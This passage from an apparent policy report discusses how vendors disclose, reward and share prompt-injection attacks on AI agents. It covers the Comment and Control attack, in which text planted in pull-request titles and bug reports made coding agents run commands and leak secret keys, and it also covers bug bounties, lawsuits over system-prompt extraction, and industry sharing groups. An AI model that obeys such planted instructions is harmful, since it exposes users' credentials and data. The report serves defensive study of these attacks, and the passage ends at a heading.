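Microsoft could therefore have stayed silent without leaving any customer exposed. In its notice for a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, Microsoft tells customers that it has already dealt with the problem and that the CVE number exists "to provide further transparency". Customers can use these records to see how often a service has had serious flaws, and other developers learn that this kind of attack works. Under OpenAI's policy, a flaw like EchoLeak would generally get no CVE number because it existed only on the provider's servers.

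### Comment and Control

The vendors in the second case made the opposite choice. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, helped by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he called Comment and Control. It worked on three agents that run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project's code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes what happened in each:

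- **Claude Code Security Review**, from Anthropic, checks proposed changes for flaws. Instructions in the title of a proposed change made it run commands and publish secret keys among its findings.
- **Gemini CLI Action**, from Google, handles routine coding tasks. Text planted in a bug report and its comments made it reveal its own access key.
- **GitHub's Copilot Agent** obeyed instructions in a part of a bug report that people can't see on the page. The attack also got past three further protections that GitHub runs around the agent, but it needed someone to assign the report to Copilot first.

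Guan reported the problem to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. When Guan showed it could, the company raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a bounty in November. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March. Google paid as well. When Guan published, none of the three had issued a CVE record or an advisory.

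The companies had some reasons. Anthropic warns in the instructions for *claude code security review* that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only changes from trusted people. Anthropic also recommends a GitHub setting that holds back every outsider's change until a maintainer approves it. The installation example points to the newest version of the code, so users who followed it would have received any fix automatically. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation, so there is no fixed version to list in a CVE record. The Next Web acknowledges that no established framework exists for disclosing such flaws.

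These are fair reasons to doubt whether a CVE number was the right tool, but they don't justify publishing no advisory. Users of these agents could protect themselves by restricting who could trigger the job or by keeping secret keys away from it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic revised its security guidance after hearing from Guan, but someone who had installed the tool months earlier had little reason to reread it. Users who had pinned an older version didn't receive the fixes, and their security scanners had no CVE number to look for.

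EchoLeak got a public record even though the customers it affected didn't need to do anything. Users exposed to Comment and Control had to act, but nobody notified them. If the purpose of an advisory is to help people protect themselves, the Comment and Control users needed one more.

The repairs were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings to the model's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command, "ps", which lists running programs. Guan expected the attack to work again with a different message, though he didn't try a full bypass. Microsoft, which had started looking because it saw people planting injections in public projects, later described an attack on another Anthropic tool for GitHub. In that attack, an injected instruction led the agent to a system file containing secret keys. Anthropic then blocked access to sensitive files of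 that type. Each repair closed one route to the keys, but the agent still read strangers' text on a machine where keys were stored.

### The records of June 2026

Two months after Guan's disclosure, CVE records appeared for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The table compares them with the record for EchoLeak.

| | EchoLeak | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
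| Issued by | Microsoft | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| Number reserved | April 9, 2025 | June 12, 2026 | June 17, 2026 |
| Record published | June 11, 2025 | June 23, 2026 | June 24, 2026 |
| Severity | 9.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| What users must do | Nothing | Update to 2.1.163 | Update to 0.39.1 and review automated jobs |

The details don't support the conclusion that criticism changed the companies' practice. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, a third-party count, found 27 records for Anthropic's products by May 12, 2026, the earliest from August 2025, before Guan sent in his report. Anthropic's customers were therefore already getting CVE numbers for flaws in software they install, and the June record continued that practice.

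The Gemini record has even less to do with hijacking. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the agent's trust in a stranger's configuration file, which let an attacker run commands without having to fool the model. Google's advisory also covers the ignored command list, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection, but the description in the CVE record omits it.

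The CVE record also came 61 days after the advisory. Teams that follow open-source advisories could have acted in April, but teams whose tools depend on CVE numbers had to wait until June. The gap was much shorter for Claude Code. The advisory database behind GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the flaw June 17, six days before the official record.

Both June CVE records concern code that the vendor could correct, and neither covers Comment and Control. They show that AI companies will assign a CVE number to a conventional software flaw in an agent they distribute, even when the attacker needs prompt injection to reach it, as with Claude Code. But they are not evidence that the companies have changed how they treat attacks that they can make harder but not fully prevent.

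### Bargury's case for open sharing

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that vendors ask for secrecy about the wrong things. He says they have borrowed coordinated disclosure from ordinary software, where it works because a vendor can remove the flaw. Prompt injection has no such fix. If a vendor blocks one message, another will appear, often on the same day, so calling the problem "fixed" gives customers a false sense of safety.

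In Bargury's view, a successful injection shows the tradeoff the vendor chose between an agent's capabilities and its risk. Customers can't judge that tradeoff without seeing what may go wrong, so he would treat injections like malware. Security teams share new malware publicly as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix. They usually share it as a hash, a short code computed from a file that lets others recognize an identical copy. Nobody claims to have fixed malware by adding one hash to a blocklist.

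Comment and Control is good evidence for his position. The vendors told users nothing during the months of private reporting, and the fixes left the basic arrangement intact. Users would have learned sooner from a public demonstration that a stranger could reach their keys.

Bargury's argument doesn't apply to flaws like the one in Claude Code. Version 2.1.163 removed the automatic approval for the whole site, which closed that route whatever words the attacker used. If the finder had published before the fix, attackers could have used the route against users who had no update to install. The same is true of the ignored command list in Gemini CLI and the consent request that attackers could switch off in Amazon's tools. Bargury accepts this, writing that vendors sometimes make risky choices without realizing it and that disclosure should concern "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

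His disagreement with coordinated disclosure is therefore mostly about attacks on the model's judgment, but a finder often can't tell which kind of attack they have found. From the outside, Guan's attack was a piece of text that made three agents misbehave. The vendor can see whether a check failed, so it makes sense for the finder to report privately at first and for the vendor to state the cause quickly. If the cause is a mistake in the vendor's code, the usual deadline allows time for a fix. If the model was simply fooled, a long embargo does little good, and the finder can publish once the vendor has limited the harm as far as it can.

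The comparison with malware is also imperfect, because a hash lets defenders recognize a malware file without showing anyone how to build it. A hash of an injection is nearly useless, since changing one word produces a different hash. Defenders therefore need the wording itself, which attackers could reuse. Publishing every working message would probably help unskilled attackers most, as the ready-made archive did in Google DeepMind's experiment.

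A finder can meet most of Bargury's aims without publishing the attack message. Customers mainly need to know what the attacker achieved, which permissions made it possible, how often it worked and what they can switch off. Defenders who want the text for training can exchange it in confidence. Vendors should write that they have blocked the reported messages, and say "fixed" only when rewording the messages no longer gets the attack through.

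### Sorting the email assistant's 40 bypasses

Suppose the email assistant's company runs each of its 40 bypasses through the test described earlier, in which a script requests the harmful action directly. It might sort them like this:

| Bypasses | Cause | Advisory | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One mistake in how the link rule compares addresses, on the company's servers | Yes, after the repair | Optional |
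| 1 | A mistake in an add-on that customers install | Yes, with the fixed version | Yes |
| 3 | A setting that lets the assistant forward mail without approval | Yes, immediately | No |
| 32 | Wording that the detector fails to recognize | No | No |

The company needs only three advisories for the first eight bypasses, because several share a cause. The case for a CVE number is clearest for the add-on, because customers must install an update and the number lets their scanners find old copies. The company can fix the link rule on its own servers before it publishes. OpenAI's policy would generally not give such a flaw a CVE number, while Microsoft numbers comparable flaws for transparency. Microsoft's practice is better for customers because it lets them see the product's record of serious flaws.

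The forwarding setting is the most urgent of the three, because customers stay exposed until they change it. The company should say plainly which setting to change and what customers will lose by changing it. If new accounts start with the risky setting, the company should change that too, because it is responsible for the defaults it chooses.

The other 32 don't merit separate advisories. Customers couldn't do anything with a notice that a particular message gets past the detector, and 32 such notices could make them overlook the three that matter. The company can train the detector on the messages, test it on newly written ones and publish the updated success rate. If the detector catches all 32 but still misses 5% of new messages, customers are hardly safer than before.

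Some events would change this decision. If attackers use one of the 32 to take a customer's data, that customer needs a private warning, whatever the cause. If testers find that half of all messages in a particular style get through, the company should publish a notice that describes the style in general terms and advises customers to require approval for risky actions until the rate falls.

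## Paying and protecting outside testers

Outsiders find many of the attacks a developer has to deal with, and they can report an attack, publish it or sell it. A bug bounty program pays them to report it. In return, the company usually gets a say in when they may publish, so a bounty can bring in more reports but leave customers knowing less.

### How a bounty works

The company first announces a scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A tester who finds a flaw in scope reports it privately, with the steps to repeat the attack. The company repeats the attack, checks whether anyone has reported it before and rates its severity. Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to help with this. The first person to send a valid report gets paid, and later finders usually get nothing. Some companies instead run a vulnerability disclosure program, which has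 similar rules but no payments.

Each of these terms affects what the public learns. If the scope excludes hijacking, a tester earns nothing for reporting an attack and may post it online or drop it. A low severity rating means a small payment and gives the company a reason not to issue an advisory. The company learns from duplicate reports how easily other people find the same attack, but customers don't see those reports.

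Publication terms have the most direct effect. If testers need the company's consent to publish, the company can keep an attack secret just by not answering. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, the early rules of OpenAI's security bounty required testers to stay silent until the company authorized disclosure, typically within 90 days. A tester still waiting after 90 days would need permission to publish, whereas Project Zero would publish without it.

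Some bounties set no date after which testers may publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Testers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. Keeping the prompts and answers secret is easy to justify, but the restriction on communications is harder to defend because a tester who thought the company had mishandled a report couldn't say so publicly.

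OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other companies' products. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* lets it, in certain circumstances, tell "appropriate third parties" about a flaw without the vendor's consent. Outside testers need a similar right, since they too will meet vendors who don't respond.

### Which AI companies accept hijacking reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They sorted the passages about AI by topic. To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently classified 100 passages and largely agreed. They also used archived pages to track changes up to August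 2025.

About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty and 16% ran an unpaid program, while 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how many accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Vendors accepting it | Vendors excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
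| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Fewer than 4% of the 264 vendors stated that they accept prompt injection reports. But a vendor that doesn't mention prompt injection may still act on it. Cursor's policy contained nothing about AI flaws, yet the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code through its agent. According to the table, no vendor excluded reports of unauthorized data access, so a tester whose injection exposes someone's mail should probably describe the exposed mail first and then explain the injection.

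The study covers what companies wrote, not how they handled the reports they received. Some of its dates also look doubtful. For example, Piao and colleagues say Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, two years before Simon Willison coined the term.

### What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic pay

At the time of the study, OpenAI sent reports about model behavior to a separate channel that paid nothing. It argued that such problems don't suit a bounty because nobody can fix them directly. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers hijacking. To qualify, an attacker's text must make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for them.

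According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI pays up to $7,500, at its discretion, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear steps for reducing it. The new program otherwise follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty, so if that bounty still requires testers to get permission to publish, those who report hijacking need it too. The first two rewards averaged $500, according to the news site DIGIT. Payments in the security bounty averaged about $591 over three months, far below the $20,000 maximum advertised at its launch.

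The 50% rule excludes attacks that would be worth a criminal's time. An email that hijacks one assistant in ten doesn't qualify, but someone who sent it to 1,000 people could expect about 100 hijacks. The office-style email that worked on ChatGPT in half of its trials would have been borderline. If the company ran 20 trials and required ten successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail the test about 41% of the time.

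Google opened a bounty program for AI flaws in October 2025. It offered up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, for an attack that makes one of its main AI products take a harmful action in a victim's account. Longpre and colleagues note that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and pays for three. It sends the fourth, attacks that only produce forbidden content, to another channel. Google also excludes jailbreaks, partly because they affect only the user's own session. A hijack affects someone other than the attacker, so the same reasoning supports paying testers who report one.

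Microsoft's bounty for Copilot offered $250 to $30,000 in 2025. The company publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws, which gives testers some idea of the payment before they start. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust ratings and rewards.

Anthropic's best-known offer paid up to $25,000 in 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. This is a different problem from hijacking, but Anthropic also pays for some hijacks, as it did for Comment and Control.

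Piao and colleagues found that 20 of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws paid the same for them as for ordinary flaws of equal severity. Nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary one.

### Why bounties benefit vendors

Rahul Telang, who worked on the earlier studies of disclosure and patching, has also studied bounties. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, built a mathematical model of a race between ethical testers and criminals to find a severe flaw. The vendor first chooses a release date and a bounty. Then *n* expert testers and *m* criminals decide how hard to search. The rewards and costs determine their effort:

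*tester's effort = K(r + p) / ((n + m)c₁)*

*criminal's effort = KW / ((n + m)c₂)*

*K* is the probability that the product still has a severe flaw when it goes on sale. A tester who finds the flaw first gains the bounty *p* and a reputation worth *r*, while a successful criminal expects to gain *W*. The costs of searching are *c₁* for testers and *c₂* for criminals. If a flaw exists, the probability that one of the testers finds it first is:

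*n/(n + m) × [1 + mK/((n + m)(n + m − 1)) × ((r + p)/c₁ − W/c₂)]*

Suppose five testers and five criminals are searching for a flaw and *K* is 0.9. Relative to the cost of searching, the flaw is worth 8 units to a criminal, and the gain in reputation is worth 2 to a tester. With no bounty, a tester finds the flaw first 35% of the time. A bounty worth 6 units gives testers and criminals the same chance of finding it first, and one worth 8 raises the testers' chance to 55%.

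Paying only testers who report privately also benefits the vendor, because it lowers the risk that someone will publish a flaw before the vendor is ready. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that customers may then remain exposed without knowing it. The longer a flaw takes to fix, the more the vendor gains from controlling when it is published, and the longer customers go uninformed. Both effects are small if the vendor can fix the flaw almost immediately.

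Many hijacking attacks never get a complete fix, so a rule that delays publication until the vendor fixes the flaw could keep the tester silent indefinitely. The vendor would benefit from the silence, while customers would keep connecting the agent to accounts they might otherwise have protected. Gal-Or and colleagues calculate what is best for the vendor's profit and don't claim that it is best for society. They recommend that policymakers encourage prompt repairs and openness after a patch.

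The model suits the email assistant's link rule better than it suits the detector. If a tester reports one message that gets past the detector, criminals can still use countless others, so the company benefits mainly by learning about new techniques and how often they work.

The model also covers private bounties, which only invited testers can enter. The vendor does best by inviting fewer experts than the number of criminals it expects, because each tester searches less hard when there are more rivals. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues suggests that this may be poor advice for finding hijacking attacks, because the contestants together broke every scenario but none broke them all alone. When success depends on trying different ideas, a small group of hardworking experts may miss attacks that a larger and more varied group would find.

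If AI helps criminals search for flaws more than it helps testers, the vendor's best bounty rises. AI also lets people send in plausible but worthless reports, which someone has to check. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many such reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) examines how hurdles meant to deter these reports affect vendors' profits. For example, a refundable deposit would discourage careless reports, but also some good testers who have little money.

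### Proposals for standard reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, calls for three changes to how AI flaws are reported. Testers would follow common rules and use a standard report form. AI companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow stated rules. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect.

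FLARE-AI, from a team that includes several of the same researchers, is a working attempt at the first and third. The tester first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of abuse material go to the proper authorities. For other reports, the answers determine which questions come next. A tester can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

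The system then produces a report that other organizations' software can read. Testers can download it or send it to all the AI companies, government agencies and public databases they choose at the same time. The system suggests recipients based on the affected product and doesn't store the report. If one email hijacked assistants from several companies, the tester could notify all of those companies with a single form.

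Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and Longpre and colleagues changed confusing terms and added missing options in response. The team hasn't yet measured whether people report more flaws with FLARE-AI or whether companies respond faster. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports through it, but a common form can't make a company accept reports of hijacking, pay for them or allow their publication. Of the 12 existing reporting systems the team compared, nine had some route to public disclosure and only three allowed anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive.

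Testers wanted the form to be short, while companies wanted it to include enough detail to reproduce the problem. In their published policies, vendors raise more basic objections to accepting reports of AI flaws at all. In the study by Piao and colleagues, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable harm and seven said the "flaw" was expected behavior. Five mentioned results they couldn't reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two argued they couldn't patch the problem.

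Some of these objections are reasonable. A company needn't pay for a rude answer that harms nobody. But a low success rate or the lack of a patch is a poor reason to reject a report. A company can accept a report without promising to pay for it.

### OpenEvidence v. Doximity

Outside testers also face legal risk, because a company can treat a test of its AI system as an attack. OpenEvidence, which offers doctors an AI system that answers medical questions, brought three such lawsuits in 2025. In the best-known one, filed on June 20, it accused Doximity, a professional network for doctors, of using prompt injection to steal trade secrets. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* describes the allegation that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to access OpenEvidence's proprietary code.

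The alleged prompts included requests that the system repeat its rules word for word. These requests were direct injection, not hijacking, but the legal argument could also affect hijacking tests, since a hijacked agent may reveal its developer's instructions.

Bush and Gray report in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that Doximity had a strong reply to the trade secret claim. Doximity argued that the information couldn't be secret because OpenEvidence had alleged that anyone could easily obtain it by asking the system. OpenEvidence then dropped the claim and based its case on unauthorized access and unfair business conduct. The companies have since settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on October 20 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

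The other two cases didn't produce a ruling on the question either. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway Medical in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled with the third company, Veracity Health, about a week later.

The Pathway case shows how little testing can lead to a lawsuit. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat by the company's chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor who used his real name but entered an invalid US provider number. By Pathway's account, OpenEvidence's system replied only that his questions were outside its scope. OpenEvidence still sought access to Pathway's source code and the destruction of its products.

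Bush and Gray believe that existing law favors treating prompt injection as an improper way to obtain a trade secret. They cite a 1970 decision against photographers who took pictures of an unfinished chemical plant from a plane. The flight was legal, but the court held that their conduct fell below accepted commercial standards. In a 2020 case, another court held that collecting data from a public website with a bot could be improper, because no person could have gathered so much by hand. But US law permits reverse engineering, and a tester who types questions into a public product can argue that they only reverse engineered it.

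The older cases concerned people who wanted a competitor's information for business use. A tester who only uses what they learn to report a flaw is in a better position. But misrepresentation legally counts as an improper means, so a tester who signs up with false credentials takes a real risk.

### What safe harbor covers

Piao and colleagues found safe harbor terms in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of the others. Such terms normally protect good-faith testing within the program's rules. If OpenEvidence's allegations are true, Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to study a rival's product and had no plan to report a flaw, so these terms would probably not have protected the company. A security tester who signed up truthfully, obtained the same instructions and reported them would have a much better claim to protection.

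The promise also has to cover more than computer-access claims. OpenEvidence sued Pathway over trade secrets, unauthorized computer access, breach of its terms of use, circumvention of technical protections and unfair competition. A company that waives only its computer-access claims could still sue a tester on the other four grounds. Its safe harbor should therefore waive all five for testers who follow the rules and override any ban on reverse engineering in its ordinary terms.

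A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-access charges over good-faith security research, but private companies can still sue. A test of an email agent may also involve an email provider, a model supplier and other connected services, so a tester with one company's permission may still break another's rules. OpenAI requires people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to follow those third parties' terms.

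### Bounty terms for the email assistant

The invented company should pay for hijacks that do harm. Getting a message past the detector takes little more than persistence, so paying for each one that passes would use up the budget without teaching the company much. It could offer these amounts, based on 100 trials that it runs itself:

| What the hijacked assistant does | 50 or more successes | 2–49 successes |
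|---|---|---|
| Leaks private data or sends mail in the user's name | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Changes or deletes something in the mailbox | $1,500 | $750 |

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of qualifying for the lower payment. The remaining terms could read as follows:

1. Testers use accounts and mailboxes that the company provides. If they see a real customer's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.
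2. The company pays once for each new technique. A reworded version of a known attack counts as new only if it gets past a fix.
3. The company replies within three business days. Within 14 days, it tells the tester whether the cause is a mistake in the code, a setting or the model's judgment.
4. If the cause is a mistake in the code, the tester may publish when customers have a fix, or on day 90 if that comes first. If it is a setting or the model's judgment, the tester may publish the result, the permissions involved and the success rate on day 45, and the exact message on day 90.
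5. If criminals are already using the attack, the tester may publish a warning without the message after seven days.
6. If the company rejects a report or considers it out of scope, the tester may publish immediately.
7. The company pays as soon as it has confirmed the attack. Payment never depends on silence after the dates above, and the tester doesn't need the company's consent to publish.
8. The company will not sue testers who follow these rules, on any of the five grounds listed above. If a third party does, the company will confirm that it authorized the test.

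The company may worry about the fourth term, because a message could still work on day 90. By then the company will have had three months to train the detector on that message and require approval for the action involved. If neither helps, customers need to know that the assistant can't safely do that job.

A small company could also struggle to review every report. It can let testers submit messages to a program that runs the 100 trials automatically, so that its staff read only the reports that qualify. Criminals could use the program to improve their attacks, so the company should limit how many messages each tester can submit per day and never show the detector's scores.

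## Sharing attack data with other defenders in confidence

A developer that doesn't want to publish its attack archive can give it to a limited group of defenders who agree not to pass it on. Security teams have exchanged malware and warnings this way for decades, and AI companies have started to do the same.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark how widely recipients may share a document. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and issued version 2.0 in August 2022.

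| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The named recipients, or the people in the meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If the sender of a document marked GREEN doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means everyone in cybersecurity, according to the reference page *Traffic Light Protocol*. A sender who wants to reach only five companies should therefore name them.

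Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* tells senders to put the label in an email's subject line and again above the information itself. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a company that wants to keep its trade secret or sue over a leak also needs a confidentiality agreement.

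### Why a fingerprint of an injection is weak

Security companies exchange malware as either a sample, which is the harmful file itself, or a fingerprint, such as the file's hash. Analysts usually pack samples in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident. A computer can check millions of files against a list of fingerprints.

Fingerprints have limits even for malware. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked the things defenders look for by how hard they are for attackers to replace, from hashes, the easiest, to the attacker's methods. Hashes are even less useful for the injections that Bargury wants to share like malware, because anyone can reword an email.

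A company could instead share a message's embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the message's meaning. Reworded versions get similar numbers, so other defenders can catch lightly reworded attacks, but they may also flag ordinary mail on the same subject. An embedding also doesn't reliably hide the message. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from their embeddings. If a message contains personal data, the company should assume that the embedding does too.

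A description of the attack's pattern stays useful for longer. The office-style email that fooled ChatGPT might be described as a routine work message that slips in a request to send out personal details, and that description still fits if the email is reworded. The target, meaning the action the attacker wants, probably changes even less often, because there are a limited number of ways to profit from someone's mailbox. A developer who hears that attackers have begun setting up forwarding rules can require approval for new rules without seeing any of the messages.

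Test cases let another company check its own product. Each contains an invented mailbox, a planted message, a user's request and a script that detects whether the agent took the harmful action. The recipient can have a model reword the planted message a hundred times and measure how often its agent fails.

Patterns and test cases can also help attackers, as the ready-made archive did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, so a developer may want to share new patterns only within a group at first. An agent that reads a file of shared injections may follow them, so senders should encrypt the file, and recipients should keep its contents out of any mailbox or folder that an agent can read.

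### Who shares AI attack data

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in AI models (such as jailbreaks and adversarial inputs), threats (such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A hijacking message could count as an adversarial input. But the FMF limits the exchange to major risks to national security and public safety, so an email used to steal one customer's invoices probably falls outside it.

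The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security. A member may use a jailbreak that another member shares to improve its safeguards or test its models, but presumably not to advertise against a competitor.

Little is public about the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The brief on permitted uses, published in May, adds that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives numbers or names an improvement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had said the details of how the agreement is used were unclear.

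The FMF plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model would have to wait. In November 2026 the FMF also proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, which grades them by the capability an attacker gains, by scope and by ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Recipients could use such a rating to decide which reports to read first. A rating for hijacking would have to work differently, since the harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

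MITRE, the nonprofit that launched the CVE catalog, runs an exchange that is easier to join. It started the AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system in use. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in the trusted group that receives the anonymized reports. MITRE based the format on STIX, an existing standard for threat data, so that security teams don't need a separate system for AI incidents.

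MITRE's work with industry has produced more public material than the FMF's agreement. This material appears in ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, along with the first of a series of rapid reports on new incidents. The team also wrote test scenarios in which prompt injection targets an organization's chatbot. Testers can choose which model to run them on, and MITRE planned to release the code.

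Of the sixteen organizations that contributed to that phase, only Microsoft also belongs to the FMF. Most of the others are banks, security companies and technology suppliers. The companies that train the leading models and the companies that use agents therefore do much of their sharing in separate groups.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed responses to AI incidents. The playbook lists what a company should send when it finds an attack or flaw, and explains how CISA may pass the information on. Companies take part voluntarily, but they may now get less information back than they did at first. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies called the Cyber Threat Alliance, says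 CISA now issues fewer alerts and blames a shortage of staff and money. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found the agency missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI group.

People disagree about whether the United States needs another institution. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. A fusion center is usually an office where analysts combine warnings from many sources. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster. He directs one of those channels, the FMF, but its history supports his point about speed. The FMF took about a year to work out the terms of its agreement, even with only six companies involved.

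Existing channels still leave out many small developers. A newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members when it proposed guidelines called SAFE in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Guidelines can help a small company organize its defenses, but the company also needs attacks to test them with.

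### Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricted access to a tool rather than a set of attacks. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The selected organizations therefore had a head start of about two months, and longer for the most sensitive work, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

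A head start is worth having if defenders use it to make lasting repairs. A browser maker that uses Mythos to find a flaw can fix it before attackers have a similar model, and the update protects everyone who installs it. How much time defenders get depends on how quickly other models catch up. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but concluded that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Meserole considers Mythos roughly on trend, since it scored 93% on a programming test against a forecast of 87%. On either view, defenders can expect a lead of months at most.

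Organizations that Anthropic didn't select have reason to complain. Meserole warned that AI-assisted attacks will probably hit small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard, because automation makes them worth attacking. Companies rarely think of such operators when choosing a small group of partners. The partners also gain a commercial advantage, since they can tell customers they tested their products with a model their competitors couldn't use.

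The complaint that confidential sharing leaves out small firms is stronger for hijacking data than for ordinary software, where those firms at least receive the patches. If six companies train their detectors on a shared archive, a seventh company's customers gain nothing. Attackers may even turn to the seventh if the other six companies' detectors become harder to evade.

Some programs try to reach defenders with few resources. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes one in which state, local and tribal governments use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to deal with first. Many local governments have fewer than five employees who work only on security. They could hardly train a detector even if given an archive of attack data, so they need finished tools or suppliers with access to the data.

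A company that runs a restricted program should publish its selection criteria and say at the start when it expects to widen access. A group that shares attack data in confidence can also give outsiders its test cases without releasing the original messages.

### How closed sharing fails

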